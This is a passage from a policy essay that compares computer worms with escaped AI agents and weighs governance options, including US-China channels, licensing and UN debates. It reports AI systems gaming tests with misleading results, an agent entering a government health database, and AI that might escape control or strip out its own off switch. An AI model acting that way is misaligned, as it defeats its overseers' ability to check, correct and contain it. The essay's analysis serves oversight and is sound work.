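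In *Import AI 467*, a newsletter about AI research, Clark suggests that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. Welchia, a worm meant to clean up after the Blaster worm, was an early attempt at this and did a lot of harm. A more capable program might avoid Welchia's mistakes, but it would still change other people's computers without permission, and its makers would have to keep control of it.

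### Are the existing arrangements enough?

Before an escape, AI is easier to govern than a worm in one important way, because a few companies in two countries do most of the development. It could be much harder to govern after an escape, because repairs might not last.

An AI system's limits are harder to check in advance, though. An analyst can find a worm's stop date by reading its code, but nobody can yet read an AI system's limits from its weights that way, so developers have to test how it behaves. The panel warns that leading systems are becoming better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. It also finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions.

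Existing response teams could probably deal with a slow, clumsy AI system if they noticed it early. They would struggle with one that kept finding new ways to break into computers, however willing they were to cooperate. Most of the protection against such a system would have to be in place before it escaped.

The arrangements for that stage are recent. Stix and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate, as signs that lawmakers are paying more attention to loss of control. The UN panel says of AI in general that most of the necessary instruments exist and that the open question is how to apply them. But it also concludes that institutions built to oversee earlier kinds of AI do not fit agents that act in the real world.

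### Danzig's case for planning with rivals

People who accept that worms are a warning still disagree about what to do. Danzig's 2018 CNAS study of how militaries lose control of technology starts from the claim that accidents with new technologies are unavoidable, because the systems are complex and opaque and interact in ways nobody has foreseen. He argues that racing ahead of rivals makes this worse, because the rivals soon get the technology too and may spend less on safety.

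Danzig thinks deterrence offers little protection because it discourages attacks but not mistakes. He also does not expect much from keeping a person in charge of the final decision. Breaking Defense explains that this person often knows only what the machines report and so is not an independent check on them.

Danzig therefore wants the United States to work with its opponents on agreed reporting, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. He also wants engineers to design systems so that failures do less harm. His report reprints a checklist from a US intelligence research agency. One question on it, which the NSA could usefully have asked about EternalBlue, is whether the country would regret developing a technology if somebody leaked, stole or copied it.

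The worms support most of this. Morris had no way to stop his worm, so no threat could have made him do so. Russia already had a reason to spare its own state oil company, without any foreign threat, and NotPetya hit it anyway. But Danzig draws the line between attacks and accidents too sharply. The prospect of paying for an accident can make a company spend more on preventing it, which is one purpose of negligence law.

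His technical advice is less convincing. In the interview he suggested building off switches into AI systems, like the date on which Stuxnet was set to stop, but that date came two years after the worm was discovered. And if AI can change its own code, as Danzig says, it might be able to remove the switch.

In September 2026, the United States and China took a step towards what he had asked for. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater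 Cooperation On AI* (2026), this is because President Trump dislikes the term AI. The two governments otherwise described the agreement in almost the same words.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argued in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the United States and China need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But by 17 November, two months after the paper, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one was sent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

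A working channel could be very useful. In 1988, Sudduth's warning contained the right fixes but sat in a mail relay while the worm spread. Governments, however, can pass on only what they know. When Hugging Face reported the July break-in to the FBI, it didn't know who or what was responsible, and OpenAI provided the answer later. Unless companies have to report incidents promptly to their own governments, Washington and Beijing may have nothing to share over a direct line.

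### Response capacity instead of bans

The Foundation for American Innovation shares Danzig's view that accidents will happen, but it is more optimistic about them. Its essay treats Morris's worm as a lucky warning, a domestic accident that did little damage and led the United States to build response teams before it faced more malicious attackers. The foundation wants a similar network for incidents involving AI agents. It opposes reflexively banning whole categories of experiments, arguing that this could hold back progress without making anybody safer.

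The network of response teams took until about 2005 to mature, which supports starting early. Bans would also do little to stop an attacker who already has a model's weights and does not intend to obey the law.

The essay takes its main idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that some complex systems will have serious accidents even under flawless management. He therefore suggested that society might redesign or abandon such systems. The essay acknowledges this but replies that society can decide that an accident costs less than a redesign. That reply is reasonable for Morris's worm, which destroyed no files, but harder to defend for NotPetya. It fails for any accident too large for people to recover and learn from.

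The essay also warns that society does not have most of two decades to prepare this time. That seems to me a reason for limits as well as response teams, since slower development would give the teams more time to form.

### Licences and slower development

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing would have been useless against the worms, because neither Morris nor the GRU would have applied for a licence. It makes more sense for frontier AI, because few companies build it and their computers are hard to hide. Licensing would also take effect before release, which is when a control body could have done the most about NotPetya.

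Licensing would not affect the open-weight models already in circulation, and one country's licensing rules would not bind developers in another. Licensing could also protect established companies from new competitors, so it would matter a good deal who writes the conditions.

Many people inside the companies want governments to be able to slow development. Clark describes *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with about 1,300 signatories from the major Western AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It says that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it leaves open who would decide when.

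At the Security Council, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify each other's compliance. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards, quick reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing newly found flaws (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Altman's measures would mostly improve the response to an incident. Bengio also wanted shared reporting, based on a common definition of an AI incident, so licensing and response capacity are compatible.

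### Loss of control at the UN

The Security Council's meeting on 23 September was its first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. It came days after the UN panel had published an account of the Hugging Face attack. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports these details and notes that 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

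The governments disagreed about nearly every proposal that would require a new institution. Shang and Tan (2026) summarise several positions in their Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. France wanted countries to write rules together at the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain stressed preventing accidents and making companies more open. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned against any "drift toward global governance". China disagreed with the United States and called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

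Altman told the UN Security Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). The Council could in principle make binding decisions, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto them. The UN's new AI bodies cannot make binding decisions. UN News (2026) describes the role of the UN's AI panel as scientific rather than regulatory, and the panel's findings feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss possible approaches.

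The UN's cyber talks have paid much less attention to loss of control. The working group that ended in 2025 had no mandate to address AI, according to EU Cyber Direct. Delegates to its successor, the Global Mechanism, discussed AI when they met in July 2026, but as a "force multiplier" that helps attackers find flaws and work faster, according to UNIDIR's summary.

An AI agent that breaks into a hospital on its own initiative is both a cyber incident and a loss of control over AI, so diplomats in each forum could leave it to the other. Although the two forums share a chair, EU Cyber Direct warns that their discussions will proceed separately without a deliberate effort to connect them.

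*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines how the norms for state behaviour in cyberspace could carry over to military AI. Such norms could help governments avoid misunderstandings about each other's weapons, but they would not cover a company's AI agents.

One of the Global Mechanism's two thematic groups is to discuss how new technologies threaten critical infrastructure. Governments could raise the problem of escaped AI agents there without creating another body, though decisions would still require consensus.
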